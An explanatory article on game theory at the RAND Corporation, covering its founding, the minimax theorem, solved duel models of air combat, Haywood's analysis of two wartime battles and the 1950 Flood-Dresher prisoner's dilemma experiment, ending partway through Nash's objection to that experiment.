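# Game theory at RAND: the early enthusiasm, the small return for strategy, and what it implies for AI strategy

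## What was RAND, and why did it invest in game theory?

The RAND Corporation is an American research organisation based in Santa Monica, California. It began in 1945 as a contract between the US Army Air Forces and an aircraft manufacturer, and through the 1950s it worked mostly for the Air Force, studying weapons, bases and how to fight a nuclear war. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician, published his first paper on it in 1928, and in 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the subject's founding book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

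After the Second World War, RAND became a leading centre of game theory. Many people there hoped it would grow into a science of war, but it did not. RAND's mathematicians solved models of duels and ran the first prisoner's dilemma experiment, while its strategists came to rely on other methods. Today, researchers use game theory to study AI strategy, meaning the choices that governments, companies and AI systems face as AI grows more powerful. They also use decision theory, the theory of how a single agent should choose, given its beliefs and aims.

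### From wartime project to corporation

Project RAND grew out of the wartime success of civilians who applied mathematics to military operations. *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*, Prasad and Schneider's essay on the organisation's early years, gives the example of the B-29 bomber. Scientists working for the Army Air Forces proposed stripping the plane's armour to save weight, against the doctrine that an unprotected bomber would be easy to shoot down. The lighter planes flew too fast for the Japanese defences, and more of them came home. By the end of the war, every Army Air Forces unit had its own operations research department.

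General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who had built up the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep civilian scientists working for the military in peacetime. In September 1945 Franklin Collbohm, a former test pilot and an executive at the Douglas Aircraft Company, brought him a plan for a military research group staffed by such scientists, and Arnold agreed before Collbohm had finished explaining it. Arnold and General Curtis LeMay found $10 million in unspent war funds to start it. Project RAND began in December 1945 under a contract with Douglas, according to *RAND Corporation*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. Its first report, in May 1946, was about the design of a satellite. In February 1948 the Air Force, by then a separate service, approved RAND's separation from Douglas. RAND became an independent non-profit corporation on 14 May 1948 and took over the contract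 on 1 November.

RAND could pursue pure mathematics without an immediate customer partly because it had considerable freedom to set its own agenda. According to RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), an anniversary volume, the founders wanted a broad mandate that emphasised long-term questions, and they wanted RAND to choose what it studied as far as possible. Its funding allowed this. Prasad and Schneider report that in the 1950s Air Force contracts accounted for 56 per cent of RAND's work and other sponsors for 7 per cent, which left more than a third of its capacity for research it chose itself.

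### The game theorists

John Williams, a mathematician and Collbohm's fifth hire, did much of the recruiting. He helped run the mathematics department, and he persuaded LeMay that the project also needed economists, political scientists and every other kind of social scientist. Many of them came through an invitation-only conference he organised in New York in 1947. Prasad and Schneider count 200 leading academics at RAND within two years. In 1950 the staff's average age was under 30.

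INFORMS lists Lloyd Shapley, J. C. C. McKinsey, Melvin Dresher, Martin Shubik, Rufus Isaacs and Richard Bellman among the early contributors to game theory at RAND. In 1949 David Blackwell, a statistician at Howard University, wrote papers for RAND with Bellman on a duel between a bomber and a fighter and on games involving bluffing. John Nash, a young Princeton mathematician who would share a Nobel prize in 1994 for his work on games, spent several summers at RAND in the early 1950s. By 1954 Dresher and McKinsey had between them written manuscripts that summarised, in Williams's words, "many scores of papers" by their colleagues and others.

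Von Neumann and Morgenstern were both consultants to RAND, which wanted a general theory of war. According to Prasad and Schneider, von Neumann's contract asked only for the time he spent shaving each day and paid him $200 a month, an average salary at the time.

### Why the theory looked made for war

When a commander sends out aircraft to search for submarines, the submarine captains will adjust to any pattern they detect, and he will adjust in turn. Ordinary methods for finding the best plan fail here because each side's best plan depends on the other's. Von Neumann's game theory offered a way to solve such problems. The historian Leonard, in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, traces its military use to the Second World War, when operations researchers applied a small part of it to strategic bombing and submarine search. RAND first took it up for similar problems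 in bombing and the pursuit of one aircraft by another.

The clearest statement of the fit between game theory and war is in *The Compleat Strategyst* (Williams, 1954), RAND's primer on game theory for readers with no mathematics beyond arithmetic. Williams compared war with a hand of poker. The players' interests conflict, and each player controls only some of what happens. An adversary controls some of the rest, and nobody controls the order of the cards. All sides have poor information, and a player can make it worse by bluffing. Williams also noted a limit to the comparison, since one tank will sometimes destroy two, whereas a pair of jacks always beats an ace-high hand. He thought the simplicity of games was the reason to begin with them.

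The rest of the theory depends on a few definitions. A *player* is a distinct set of interests, so a partnership at bridge, or a whole air force, can count as one player. A *strategy* is a complete plan, with a response to anything the enemy or chance may do, though it need not be a good one. A *payoff* is the number that says how good an outcome is for a player. In a *zero-sum game* one player's gain always equals the other's loss, as when two people play cards for money. In a *non-zero-sum game* some outcomes are better for both players than others.

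### Two bombers and a fighter

Williams illustrated the method with a small military story. Blue sends out two bombers. One carries the bomb, and the other carries equipment such as radar jammers. The formation gives one position better cover from the other plane's guns, so call the two positions protected and exposed. A Red fighter has time for one pass at one plane. If it attacks the bomb carrier, the carrier survives 80 per cent of the time in the protected position and 60 per cent in the exposed one. If it attacks the other plane, the carrier always survives. Blue wants the carrier to get through and Red wants to stop it, which makes the game zero-sum. The payoffs to Blue are the carrier's chances of survival, in per cent:

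| | Red attacks the exposed position | Red attacks the protected position |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue puts the bomb in the exposed position** | 60 | 100 |
| **Blue puts the bomb in the protected position** | 100 | 80 |

Neither side has a *dominant strategy*, an action that is best whatever the other player does. The better place for Blue to put the bomb depends on where Red attacks, and the better target for Red depends on where the bomb is.

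The common-sense choice is to put the bomb in the protected position. This guarantees Blue a survival rate of 80 per cent, while the other position guarantees only 60. But if Blue always does this, Red will learn to attack the protected position and hold Blue to exactly 80. Red is no better off with a fixed habit, since Blue can answer either one with a survival rate of 100. This leaves open where between 80 and 100 per cent the survival rate will fall.

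Von Neumann's answer was a *mixed strategy*, a choice among actions made at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose Blue puts the bomb in the exposed position with probability p and in the protected position with probability 1 − p. The carrier's average chance of survival is then:

- 60p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 40p, if Red attacks the exposed position;
- 100p + 80(1 − p) = 80 + 20p, if Red attacks the protected position.

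As p rises, the first figure falls and the second rises. Blue can count only on the lower figure, which is highest when the two are equal. Setting 100 − 40p = 80 + 20p gives 60p = 20, so p = 1/3, and both figures are then 86⅔ per cent. Blue should roll a die before each mission and put the bomb in the exposed position on a roll of one or two, and in the protected position otherwise.

Red can do the same calculation. If the fighter attacks the exposed position one time in three, the carrier's chance of survival is 86⅔ per cent wherever Blue puts the bomb. So Blue can guarantee an average of at least 86⅔ per cent, and Red can hold Blue to that average, whatever the other does. These two strategies are the *minimax solution*, the strategies in a two-person zero-sum game that guarantee each player the best worst case. Game theorists call 86⅔ the value of the game. Blue's gain over common sense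 is modest, about 8 per cent more bombs past the fighters by Williams's reckoning. The guarantee holds even if Red knows Blue's odds and all its past choices, as long as Red doesn't know the next roll of the die.

What von Neumann proved is that such a solution exists for every two-person zero-sum game in which each side has a finite list of strategies. Write a(i, j) for the payoff to Blue when Blue uses strategy i and Red uses strategy j, and let p and q be the two sides' lists of probabilities. The theorem is that

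max over p of min over q of Σ p(i) a(i, j) q(j) = min over q of max over p of Σ p(i) a(i, j) q(j).

The left side is the most that Blue can guarantee itself, and the right side is the least to which Red can hold Blue. Sometimes the two sides are equal even if neither player chooses at random, and the game then has a saddle point. According to Williams, a table of random numbers has a saddle point two times in three if it is two by two, three times in ten if it is three by three, and less than once in a thousand if it is nine by nine. Good play in larger games therefore usually involves choosing at random.

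Game theory could also give a staff officer surprising advice that he might not reach unaided, along with a proof. In another of Williams's examples, Blue has two installations, one worth three times as much as the other, and can defend only one. Red can attack only one. The solution has Blue guard the more valuable site three times in four, as one would expect, but it has Red attack the less valuable site three times in four.

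### What the supporters promised

A theorem of this kind was easy to oversell. Williams could cite the mathematician A. H. Copeland, who wrote in 1945 that posterity might count von Neumann and Morgenstern's book among "the major scientific achievements of the first half of the twentieth century". Few people could check, since the book was 641 pages long and required a lot of mathematics. John McDonald, a journalist at *Fortune* magazine, interviewed von Neumann and Morgenstern at length and in 1950 published a short, lively version, *Strategy in Poker, Business and War*, which the historian Lawrence Freedman describes in Engelsberg Ideas' *John McDonald*. McDonald promised a general theory of strategy that would apply to cards, business and war, and wrote that "War is chance, and minimax must be its modern philosophy."

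RAND's own publications were more careful. McKinsey's textbook, *Introduction to the Theory of Games* (1952), offered the theory for use in economics, statistics and military strategy, as well as in chess, bridge and poker. Williams wrote in the preface to his primer that the idea for it came from a group interested first in military applications, particularly those of the Air Force. He thought game theory, "or something like it", might become an important force in many areas of life. He compared it to Newton's theory of gravitation, which also leaves out almost everything yet predicts how the planets move. But he considered gravitation mature, while game theory was a "lusty infant" that might die of a plague or grow up to be great, and for the present was "capable only of scattered contributions".

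The boldest claim came from a journalist. Williams, who ran RAND's mathematics department, hedged but still had large hopes. He called the work in part an act of faith, based on the record of oversimplified theories in physics, and wondered whether games might yield a new mathematics that would do for human conflict what calculus had done for physical science. Prasad and Schneider write that staff at RAND also hoped for a "science of warfare" from early systems analysis, RAND's method of comparing whole military systems by cost and effect under varied assumptions.

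### What the theorem covers

The minimax theorem holds for two players with exactly opposed interests, a finite list of strategies on each side, and a payoff in every cell of the table. Each condition is hard to meet outside card games, and Williams acknowledged most of these difficulties. Coalitions form and break in games with three or more players, and he left such games out of his book. The payoffs must all be in the same unit. A table with dollars in one cell, grams of uranium in another and lives in a third has no solution until somebody sets exchange rates among them, and he wrote that game theory does not address what to measure.

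Even the zero-sum condition is fragile, as Williams showed with a game in which every cell of the table averages zero. In one cell the players win or lose 1 on a fair coin toss, and in another they win or lose 1,000. The averages are equal, but the second cell is worse for a player whom a loss of 1,000 would ruin, so an accurate table has to reflect what each outcome is worth to each side. Once it does, there is little reason to expect one side's gain to equal the other's loss. The game has probably become non-zero-sum, and Williams admitted that "we do not know much" about such games.

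Nash had supplied the main idea for them. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. The two mixed strategies in the bomber story form one, because Blue does equally well in either position given Red's odds, and the same holds for Red given Blue's odds. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, if players may mix strategies. His theorem covers many more games than von Neumann's but gives a weaker guarantee. Blue's minimax strategy protects Blue whatever Red does. In a non-zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is sure to be a good choice only if the other player keeps to the same equilibrium, and there may be several. For example, two convoys that meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or if both keep right, and the mathematics does not determine which they will do.

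Caution can also leave both players worse off in such games. Williams ended with an example in which Blue and Red each have three strategies and a bank pays Blue's winnings and collects Red's losses. If each side looks only at its own payoffs and uses the minimax reasoning that worked so well against the fighter, playing for the best worst case, Blue wins about 2.4 on average and Red loses 3¼. If Blue instead plays its first strategy and Red its second, Blue wins 6 and Red loses nothing, the best result in the table for both.

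A fight between a bomber and a fighter over a target is close to a zero-sum game, but a science of strategy had to deal with governments that would both rather avoid a war, whose interests are not entirely opposed. In 1954 there was no agreed theory of how such players should behave, how they should divide the gains from cooperating, or when one should accept a loss to punish the other. Williams called the subject controversial and thought that mathematicians needed data from real life and from laboratory experiments. Two of his colleagues at RAND, Dresher and Merrill Flood, had already tried such an experiment.

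## What did the duel models solve, and what did they leave out?

In the late 1940s RAND's mathematicians modeled fights between aircraft as duels and solved several of these models exactly. Such fights nearly meet the conditions of the minimax theorem, and weapons tests can supply some of the numbers the models need.

### The one-bullet duel

A classroom sheet, *David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels* (2003), quotes Blackwell's account of how the work began. He and some colleagues at RAND were discussing a problem in which two people advance on each other, each with a one-bullet gun. When should they shoot? A shot from far off will probably miss, and a duellist who misses must keep advancing. Waiting improves the aim but gives the other person the chance to shoot first. "It took us about a day to develop the theory of that duel," Blackwell recalled. He then had the idea of making the guns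 silent, so that an unhurt duellist can't tell whether the other has fired. Mathematicians call the original problem a noisy duel and Blackwell's variation a silent duel.

In either duel, time runs from 0, when the duellists are far apart, to 1, when they meet. Blue's accuracy p(t) is the probability that Blue hits if it fires at time t, and q(t) is the same for Red. Both start at 0 and rise steadily to 1. Blue's payoff is +1 if only Red is hit, −1 if only Blue is hit, and 0 if both are hit or neither is. A strategy is a planned moment to fire, x for Blue and y for Red.

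The duellists can fire at any moment between 0 and 1, so each has infinitely many strategies, and von Neumann's theorem covers only games with finitely many. Some infinite games have no solution. *Three Way Duels* (Ha, 2019), a thesis from Delft University of Technology, gives an example in which one player can guarantee an average payoff of no more than 1/3, while the other can only keep that average from exceeding 3/7. Duels over when to fire do have solutions, but researchers have to work them out case by case.

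### When each side hears the shot

In the noisy duel, a duellist who hears the other fire and miss should wait until time 1, when a miss is impossible. A player who fires first and misses is therefore as good as dead. If Blue fires first at time x, it wins with probability p(x) and loses with probability 1 − p(x). Blue's average payoff is then:

- 2p(x) − 1, if Blue fires first;
- p(x) − q(x), if both fire at the same moment;
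- 1 − 2q(y), if Red fires first at time y.

Suppose that at some moment Blue would hit half the time and Red three times in ten. An even chance may look good enough to Blue, but if Red fired at that moment Blue would win seven times in ten, so Blue would rather let Red go first and should wait. Later the two accuracies reach 60 and 40 per cent. Blue now wins 60 per cent of the time whichever of them fires, and waiting any longer only invites Red to fire just before Blue does. The right moment, t*, is the one at which the two accuracies add up to one:

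p(t*) + q(t*) = 1.

To check this, suppose Blue plans to fire at t*, and to hold its bullet until time 1 if Red fires earlier and misses. If Red plans to fire later than t*, Blue gets 2p(t*) − 1. If Red fires at t* too, Blue gets p(t*) − q(t*), which equals 2p(t*) − 1. If Red fires at an earlier time y, Blue gets 1 − 2q(y), which is more, because Red is less accurate then. So Blue can guarantee 2p(t*) − 1. The same argument for Red shows that Red can keep Blue from getting more, so neither side needs to choose its firing time at random.

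If both accuracies equal t, both players fire at 1/2 and the duel is even. Ha also works out a duel in which Red is short-sighted, so Blue's accuracy is still t but Red's is t², which is lower until the very end. The condition becomes t + t² = 1, so t* = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Blue then hits with probability 0.618 and Red with probability 0.382, and the value of the duel to Blue is √5 − 2, about 0.236. Both players fire at this same moment, later than they would if their eyesight were equal, because Red's weakness lets Blue wait for a better aim.

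### When the guns are silent

A player in the silent duel who has survived so far learns nothing from it about the other's bullet. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Duel* gives Blue's payoffs for any pair of accuracy curves:

- p(x) − (1 − p(x))q(y), if Blue fires first;
- p(x) − q(x), if both fire at the same moment;
- −q(y) + (1 − q(y))p(x), if Red fires first.

In the first line, Blue either hits or misses. If Blue misses, he has to survive Red's shot at time y, which Red takes without knowing that it is safe to wait. Both may now miss, so draws are common.

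Let both accuracies equal t again. Firing at time 1/2, the solution of the noisy duel, now fails because Red can fire an instant earlier and hit about half the time. When Red misses, Blue hits half the time. Blue therefore wins a quarter of the duels and loses half, for an average of −1/4. If Blue fires at any fixed time a, Red can do the same and hold Blue to an average of −a². Blue therefore has to choose its moment at random, and since there are infinitely many moments, its mixed strategy is a probability density f. The chance of firing within a very short interval around time x is f(x) multiplied by the length of the interval.

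The density follows from a condition that held in the bomber story too: Blue should mix so that Red's choice makes no difference. Suppose Blue never fires before some time a. Write G(y) for the probability that Blue has fired and hit by time y if Red has not stopped it, and m for G(1), the probability that Blue's shot hits at all. Now let Red fire at time y, somewhere between a and 1. Blue wins if it has already hit, or if Red misses and Blue hits later. Red wins if Blue has not already hit and Red's shot does. The two players have the same accuracy, so the duel is even and these probabilities must be equal:

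G(y) + (1 − y)(m − G(y)) = y(1 − G(y)).

Solving for G(y) gives G(y) = (1 + m)/2 − m/(2y). At y = 1 the right-hand side is 1/2, and G(1) is m by definition, so m = 1/2. Therefore

G(y) = 3/4 − 1/(4y).

This is zero at y = 1/3, which must be the earliest time at which Blue fires. The rate at which G rises at time y is the density there multiplied by the accuracy, y f(y), and the slope of the formula is 1/(4y²). So

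f(y) = 1/(4y³), for y from 1/3 to 1.

The total probability is (1/8)(9 − 1) = 1, as it should be. Ha derives the same density with a longer argument that uses a differential equation.

With this density, if Red fires at any time y from 1/3 onwards, Blue and Red each win with probability (1 + y)/4. At y = 1/3 each wins a third of the duels and a third are draws. At y = 1 each wins half and there are no draws. Red's timing in this range changes how often somebody dies but gives neither side an advantage. Firing before 1/3 is worse for Red, since Blue's average payoff is then 1/2 − 3y/2, which is positive. The best plan for either duellist is to hold fire for the first third of the approach and then fire at a random moment, with earlier moments much more likely. Half of all shots come before time 0.45, and the average firing time is 1/2, which is when the noisy duellists fire.

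The solution depends on details of the set-up. Ha considers duellists who find their guns empty and have to reload, so that neither can fire before time b, when their accuracy is already b. If b is at most 1/3, the solution doesn't change. If b is above 1/2, both should fire at once. For values in between, they should sometimes fire at once and sometimes wait. With b = 0.4, for example, a duellist should fire immediately five times in eight, and otherwise wait until at least time 0.5. The need for random timing also depends on the assumption that a duellist can always fire a split second sooner. It disappears in a version on the classroom sheet on Blackwell, where the players may fire only after a whole number of seconds from one to six, with a hit probability of one sixth after one second, two sixths after two, and so on. A player who fires after three seconds has at least an even chance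 against any opponent, because an opponent who fires earlier must do so at least a full second earlier, with at most a one-third chance of hitting.

### From pistols to aircraft

RAND's memoranda of 1949 moved the duel towards air combat by changing one feature at a time. *A Bomber-Fighter Duel* (Bellman and Blackwell, 1949) gave the two sides different weapons, with a fighter that can fire a single burst of rockets and a bomber that defends itself by firing intermittently. The statistician Girshick generalised the silent duel with one bullet each to arbitrary accuracy, in a paper that RAND's *M. A. Girshick* page dates to 1949.

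Shapley (1949), in *Note on Duels with Continuous Firing*, proved that players in certain duels don't need mixed strategies if they can vary their rate of fire continuously. Intuitively, a gunner with plenty of ammunition can spread his bullets over time, whereas a duellist with one bullet can spread only the probability of firing it. This mattered in practice because it is easier to teach a gunner a schedule of fire than to have him randomize his shots.

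Quade (1949), in *The Duel with Time of Flight Not Zero*, dropped the assumption that a shot arrives the instant a player fires it. If shells take time to arrive, a gunner can die before his own shell lands, and the two sides can kill each other with shots fired seconds apart. Quade worked out each side's chance of surviving the other's uninterrupted fire. Bellman, Blackwell and Lasalle (1949), in *Application of Theory of Games to Identification of Friend and Foe*, analysed the problem of identifying an aircraft before firing on it as a game for a player with two courses of action. Game theory suits this problem because an enemy pilot will try to pass for a friend if he can.

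RAND also tried larger games. Norman Dalkey, a RAND analyst, looked back on them in a January 1964 talk, *Games and Simulations* (Dalkey 1964). He said his colleagues had solved general games of attack and defence early on, and later several duels over the timing of missile fire. They also built a game of air war over a whole theatre, which they played first on an analogue computer and then on an IBM 701, one of the first commercial digital computers. On the IBM 701 they ran a large sample of strategies for each side and picked out the good ones by inspection. In the end they solved a simplified form of the game on paper.

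The theatre games concern how to divide aircraft among tasks. *A Game Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War* (Berkovitz and Dresher, 1959) solves a version in which each side chooses before every strike how many planes to send against the enemy's air force, how many to keep for defence, and how many to use in support of its troops. Only troop support adds to the payoff. The other two tasks matter because they determine how many planes each side will have later, so the game is about when to stop fighting for control of the air and start supporting the troops, a real problem for air commanders that common sense doesn't settle.

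Caywood and Thomas (1955), working along the same lines outside RAND at the University of Chicago's Institute for Air Weapons Research, discussed how to compare weapons that nobody had built yet in *Applications of Game Theory in Fighter Versus Bomber Combat*. The performance of a proposed fighter depends on both pilots' tactics, which are easy to change, so a comparison that fixes the tactics in advance may favour a weapon that an alert enemy would soon defeat. Caywood and Thomas proposed comparing the weapons on the assumption that both pilots play rationally. This is probably the best use anyone proposed for the duel models, since it requires no pilot to follow the solution.

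### Haywood's two battles

The best-known attempt to compare the theory with real battles was a 1954 article by O. G. Haywood, an American officer who had begun the analysis as a student at the Air War College. He examined two decisions from the Second World War. *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, by Zagare and Slantchev, reports that he found the commanders' choices in each battle matched the minimax solution. He thought this both supported the theory and explained the battles.

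One was the Battle of the Bismarck Sea. In early 1943 General George Kenney, who commanded the Allied air forces in the south-west Pacific, expected a Japanese convoy to sail from Rabaul to Lae in New Guinea. It could pass north of the island of New Britain, where the forecast was for rain, or south of it, where the weather would be clear. Either way the voyage would take three days. Kenney had to decide where to concentrate his reconnaissance aircraft, and the payoff is the number of days of bombing he could expect:

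| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
|---|---|---|
| **Kenney searches mainly in the north** | 2 | 2 |
| **Kenney searches mainly in the south** | 1 | 3 |

Kenney is sure of two days of bombing if he searches in the north, but only one if he searches in the south. The convoy faces at most two days in the north and up to three in the south. Both sides' cautious choice is north, and the game has a saddle point at two days. Kenney did search in the north, the convoy sailed there, and his aircraft destroyed it.

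The other case was the fighting around Avranches in Normandy in August 1944. American troops had broken out through a narrow gap on the coast. General Omar Bradley had to decide whether to use his reserve to reinforce the gap, send it east, or hold it back for a day. Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, the German commander, could attack towards the gap or withdraw. The theory fits this case less closely. Bradley does best to send the reserve east if the Germans withdraw and to hold it if they attack, so the table has no saddle point and the minimax solution is a mixed strategy. Bradley held his reserve. Kluge was inclined to withdraw, but Hitler ordered him to attack, and the Allies trapped much of his army.

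Haywood's article became one of the most cited in military operations research, but its evidence is weak. He covered only two battles and wrote the tables after their outcomes were known. A more serious problem is that American doctrine already told commanders to plan for what the enemy could do, not for what they guessed he would do. An officer who followed the manual would have made the same choices without game theory. Haywood made this likeness between doctrine and theory the theme of his article, but it means that the battles can't show that the theory adds anything to the manual. The Bismarck Sea game was also nearly trivial, since sailing north was never worse for the convoy than sailing south, whatever Kenney did. The theory does go beyond the manual in its mixed strategies, but Haywood conceded that these were harder for commanders to accept and thought they might suit small units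 best.

Ravid (1990), in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, added an objection based on facts that emerged long after Haywood wrote and that, in his view, bear on the core of Haywood's article. Minimax caution makes sense for a commander who doesn't know what the enemy will do, but one who has read the enemy's orders can choose the best reply to them. How extensively Allied commanders had been reading German signals remained secret until the 1970s.

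### What the models needed

To use the solution of a noisy duel, a pilot has to know both accuracy curves. An air force can measure its own guns on a firing range, but it has to estimate the enemy's, and a wrong estimate can lower the pilot's chance of winning. Suppose that at time t Blue's accuracy is t and Red's is t², but Blue believes that Red is as accurate as itself. Blue then fires at 0.5 instead of 0.618, and its chance of winning against a Red that waits falls from 62 per cent to 50. Now suppose that Red's accuracy is also t, but Blue believes it is t². Blue waits for 0.618, Red fires just before that, and Blue's chance falls from 50 per cent to 38. Each mistake lowers Blue's chance by about 12 percentage points, which is as much as its better accuracy added in the first case.

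Some of the data did exist. Dalkey thought that military analysts often understood the separate parts of a battle well, such as the operation of an aircraft, the damage from a bomb or the path of an interceptor. They had trouble with the combined effect, above all for new weapons that nobody had used in combat. The introduction to *RAND Air Defense Analysis* (1951), a working paper for the Air Force, acknowledged this difficulty. The study drew on facts, experience and "intuitive considerations", and involved so many assumptions that RAND thought they needed continuing review. The larger games needed numbers that were even harder to find. *Optimal Tactics in a Multistrike Air Campaign* (Dresher, 1954) derived the best tactics as a function of the attrition parameters, which describe how fast each side's missions wear down the other's forces. To use these results, a commander would have to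 know those rates before fighting the campaign that reveals them.

The duel also gives the same score, zero, to a fight in which both sides die and one in which both survive. A country defending its cities against atomic bombers would gladly lose a fighter for every bomber it shot down. An analyst can change the scores to reflect this, but, as Williams had pointed out, the theory doesn't determine how many fighters a bomber is worth.

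The rules of the duel are also inputs. Each duellist knows that there is one opponent with one bullet and that neither will turn back. Real pilots arrive in formations, break off when they are in trouble, and often don't see each other until late. Later work relaxed some of these assumptions, but each step towards realism added to what a user would have to know. In *A Single-Shot Noisy Duel with Detection Uncertainty* (1971), Red can see Blue throughout but Blue spots Red only at some uncertain distance, which is much closer to real air combat. The solution then requires the probability of detection at each distance as well as the two accuracy curves.

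### Did any result change a tactic or a weapon?

Dalkey is the best witness on this, since he worked at RAND and was speaking to missile defence specialists who wanted to know what the method could do. He recalled a large early effort and widespread attempts at military application. But "the initial enthusiasm died down rather quickly", and little work on applications continued. One reason was that even quite simple games with interesting military content proved extremely hard to solve, and no one found a powerful general method of computing the answers. If both sides could attack and defend, the problem looked "utterly hopeless" even with the most powerful computers of the time.

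He also thought military science was too undeveloped to justify the simplifications in the games RAND had solved, so their results were only hypotheses that needed testing. He saw no good way to test them, because actual engagements were too rare and field exercises were a doubtful imitation of war that usually gave ambiguous results. He proposed checking the abstract games against detailed computer simulations, but warned against taking the simulations for reality.

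Dalkey's talk mentions no tactic that a squadron adopted because of a solved game, and no weapon that the Air Force bought, redesigned or rejected because of one. This is some evidence that there were no such cases, because Dalkey was defending game theory. He thought the prevailing pessimism about its military use was premature, and a success in the field would have been his strongest argument. The omission isn't proof, since much of the work on tactics was secret and a result can influence people who never cite it.

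The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, has a file list titled *Index of /afhracollection/RAND studies*. It includes a sequel to the bomber and fighter duel, the paper on friend and foe, and a 1951 study of military doctrine and von Neumann's theory, but a file list can't show that anyone flew differently because of these papers. The Navy came close to being a direct customer. *A Game Theory Model of Convoy Routing* (1962) condenses a 1953 paper for the Navy's Operations Evaluation Group, in which one side distributes ships and escorts among several routes and the other distributes submarines. The published version leaves out the numerical calculations and gives its method as the first reason for interest. Zagare and Slantchev judge that the earliest military applications of game theory, including Haywood's, had little or no effect on the study of international relations,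 though they allow that the theory may have mattered to some defence planners.

No documented case has emerged in which the solution of a duel changed a tactic or a weapon. The models may still have trained people to ask how an enemy would adapt, which is the value RAND's analysts found in them much later. *A Simple Game-Theoretic Approach to Suppression of Enemy Defenses* (Mesic and Hamilton, 2004) treats attacks on air defences as a two-player game to study how an intelligent opponent would respond to different levels of threat.

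Dalkey thought the situation was "by no means hopeless" for small zero-sum fights of this kind. The other reason he gave for the loss of enthusiasm was that most military problems above the level of a battle are not zero-sum.

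## What did RAND's prisoner's dilemma experiment show?

In January 1950 Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play the same small game against each other a hundred times for pennies. The players were Armen Alchian, a UCLA economist who also worked for RAND, and John Williams, the RAND mathematician who later wrote the primer on games. The game was non-zero-sum, and Nash's equilibrium gave a clear prediction for it. Flood and Dresher expected the game to be a hard test of that prediction, because both players would earn much less by following it than by cooperating.

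### The game and its name

In each round both men chose one of two moves, and they could tell each other nothing except which move they had chosen. These are the payoffs in cents, with Alchian's first and with the labels that game theorists now use for the moves:

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

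If Williams cooperates, Alchian gets 1 cent by defecting and ½ cent by cooperating. If Williams defects, Alchian gets 0 by defecting and loses 1 cent by cooperating. Defecting is therefore dominant for Alchian, and the same check shows that it is dominant for Williams. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, yet each man would earn half a cent more if both cooperated. This makes the game a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which defecting is dominant for both players though both would do better if both cooperated.

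EconPort's teaching page *The Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general form as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. Repeated play adds a second condition, 2R > T + S, which means that players who take turns exploiting each other earn less than players who cooperate throughout. Alchian's payoffs (1, ½, 0, −1) and Williams's (2, 1, ½, −1) meet both conditions, but steady cooperation pays Williams twice as much as Alchian.

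Later that year, Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis supervisor at Princeton, saw the game on Dresher's blackboard and made up a story to explain it to psychologists at Stanford. In the story, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms and press each to confess. Each will get a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both will do better if neither confesses than if both do. Many accounts also credit Tucker with the name, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* treats this as doubtful.

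### A hundred rounds

If the two men had defected in every round, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. If they had always cooperated, Alchian would have earned 50 cents and Williams a dollar. The economist Alvin Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reports that Alchian actually earned 40 cents and Williams 65.

According to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a web page about the session, Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times. The earnings confirm these counts. Suppose both men cooperated in n rounds. Then Alchian cooperated alone in 68 − n rounds and Williams alone in 78 − n, so Alchian earned ½n − (68 − n) + (78 − n) = 10 + ½n cents. This equals 40 only if n is 60. The other numbers follow, and they give Williams exactly 65 cents:

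| | Rounds | Alchian's cents | Williams's cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| **Only Alchian cooperates** | 8 | −8 | 16 |
| **Only Williams cooperates** | 18 | 18 | −18 |
| **Both defect** | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | 100 | 40 | 65 |

The equilibrium outcome occurred in only 14 rounds. The men together earned $1.05, about midway between the 50 cents they would have earned at equilibrium and the $1.50 they could have earned.

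Each man also wrote down comments as he played. Alchian at first expected both of them to defect, while Williams saw at once that cooperation would pay and started cooperating. After about ten rounds both were cooperating. But Alchian kept defecting now and then, and Williams punished him each time by defecting in the next round. Williams's comments grew angrier. He called Alchian an "opportunist, knave" and wrote, "He's crazy. I'll teach him the hard way." Alchian complained, "He won't share. He'll punish me for trying!"

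Yudkowsky (2009), in *Fairness vs. Goodness*, reads this as a disagreement about what makes an outcome good. Alchian wanted the two totals to be roughly equal, and Williams wanted the largest combined total. If Alchian had defected in one round out of five and Williams had always cooperated, each would have earned 60 cents, which for Williams is still better than the equilibrium. Their combined total would have been $1.20 instead of $1.50. Williams could have kept it at $1.50 by giving Alchian 25 cents afterwards, leaving each with 75 cents, but the players could exchange only moves and had no way to arrange that.

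Williams also had a case, because each man would have earned exactly 50 cents more if both had always cooperated than if both had always defected. The deal looks unequal only if one measures from zero, and nothing in the payoff table determines which baseline to use.

### Nash's objection

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the hypothesis that people tend to play Nash equilibrium strategies. Nash disagreed, and they printed his comments with their report.

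Nash objected that the experiment amounted to "one large multimove game", which would make it a single test rather than a hundred. A strategy had to cover all hundred rounds, including replies to the other player's moves. The rounds of a zero-sum game can be treated as separate, but here each player was clearly reacting to the other's earlier moves.

Nash then described a pair of strategies for the long game, in which each man cooperates until the other defects and from then on always defects. He called these strategies "very nearly at equilibrium". If Williams plays this way, Alchian does best to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, when Williams can no longer punish him. That earns him half a cent more than the 50 cents he would get by cooperating throughout. Williams can likewise gain one cent on top of a dollar.

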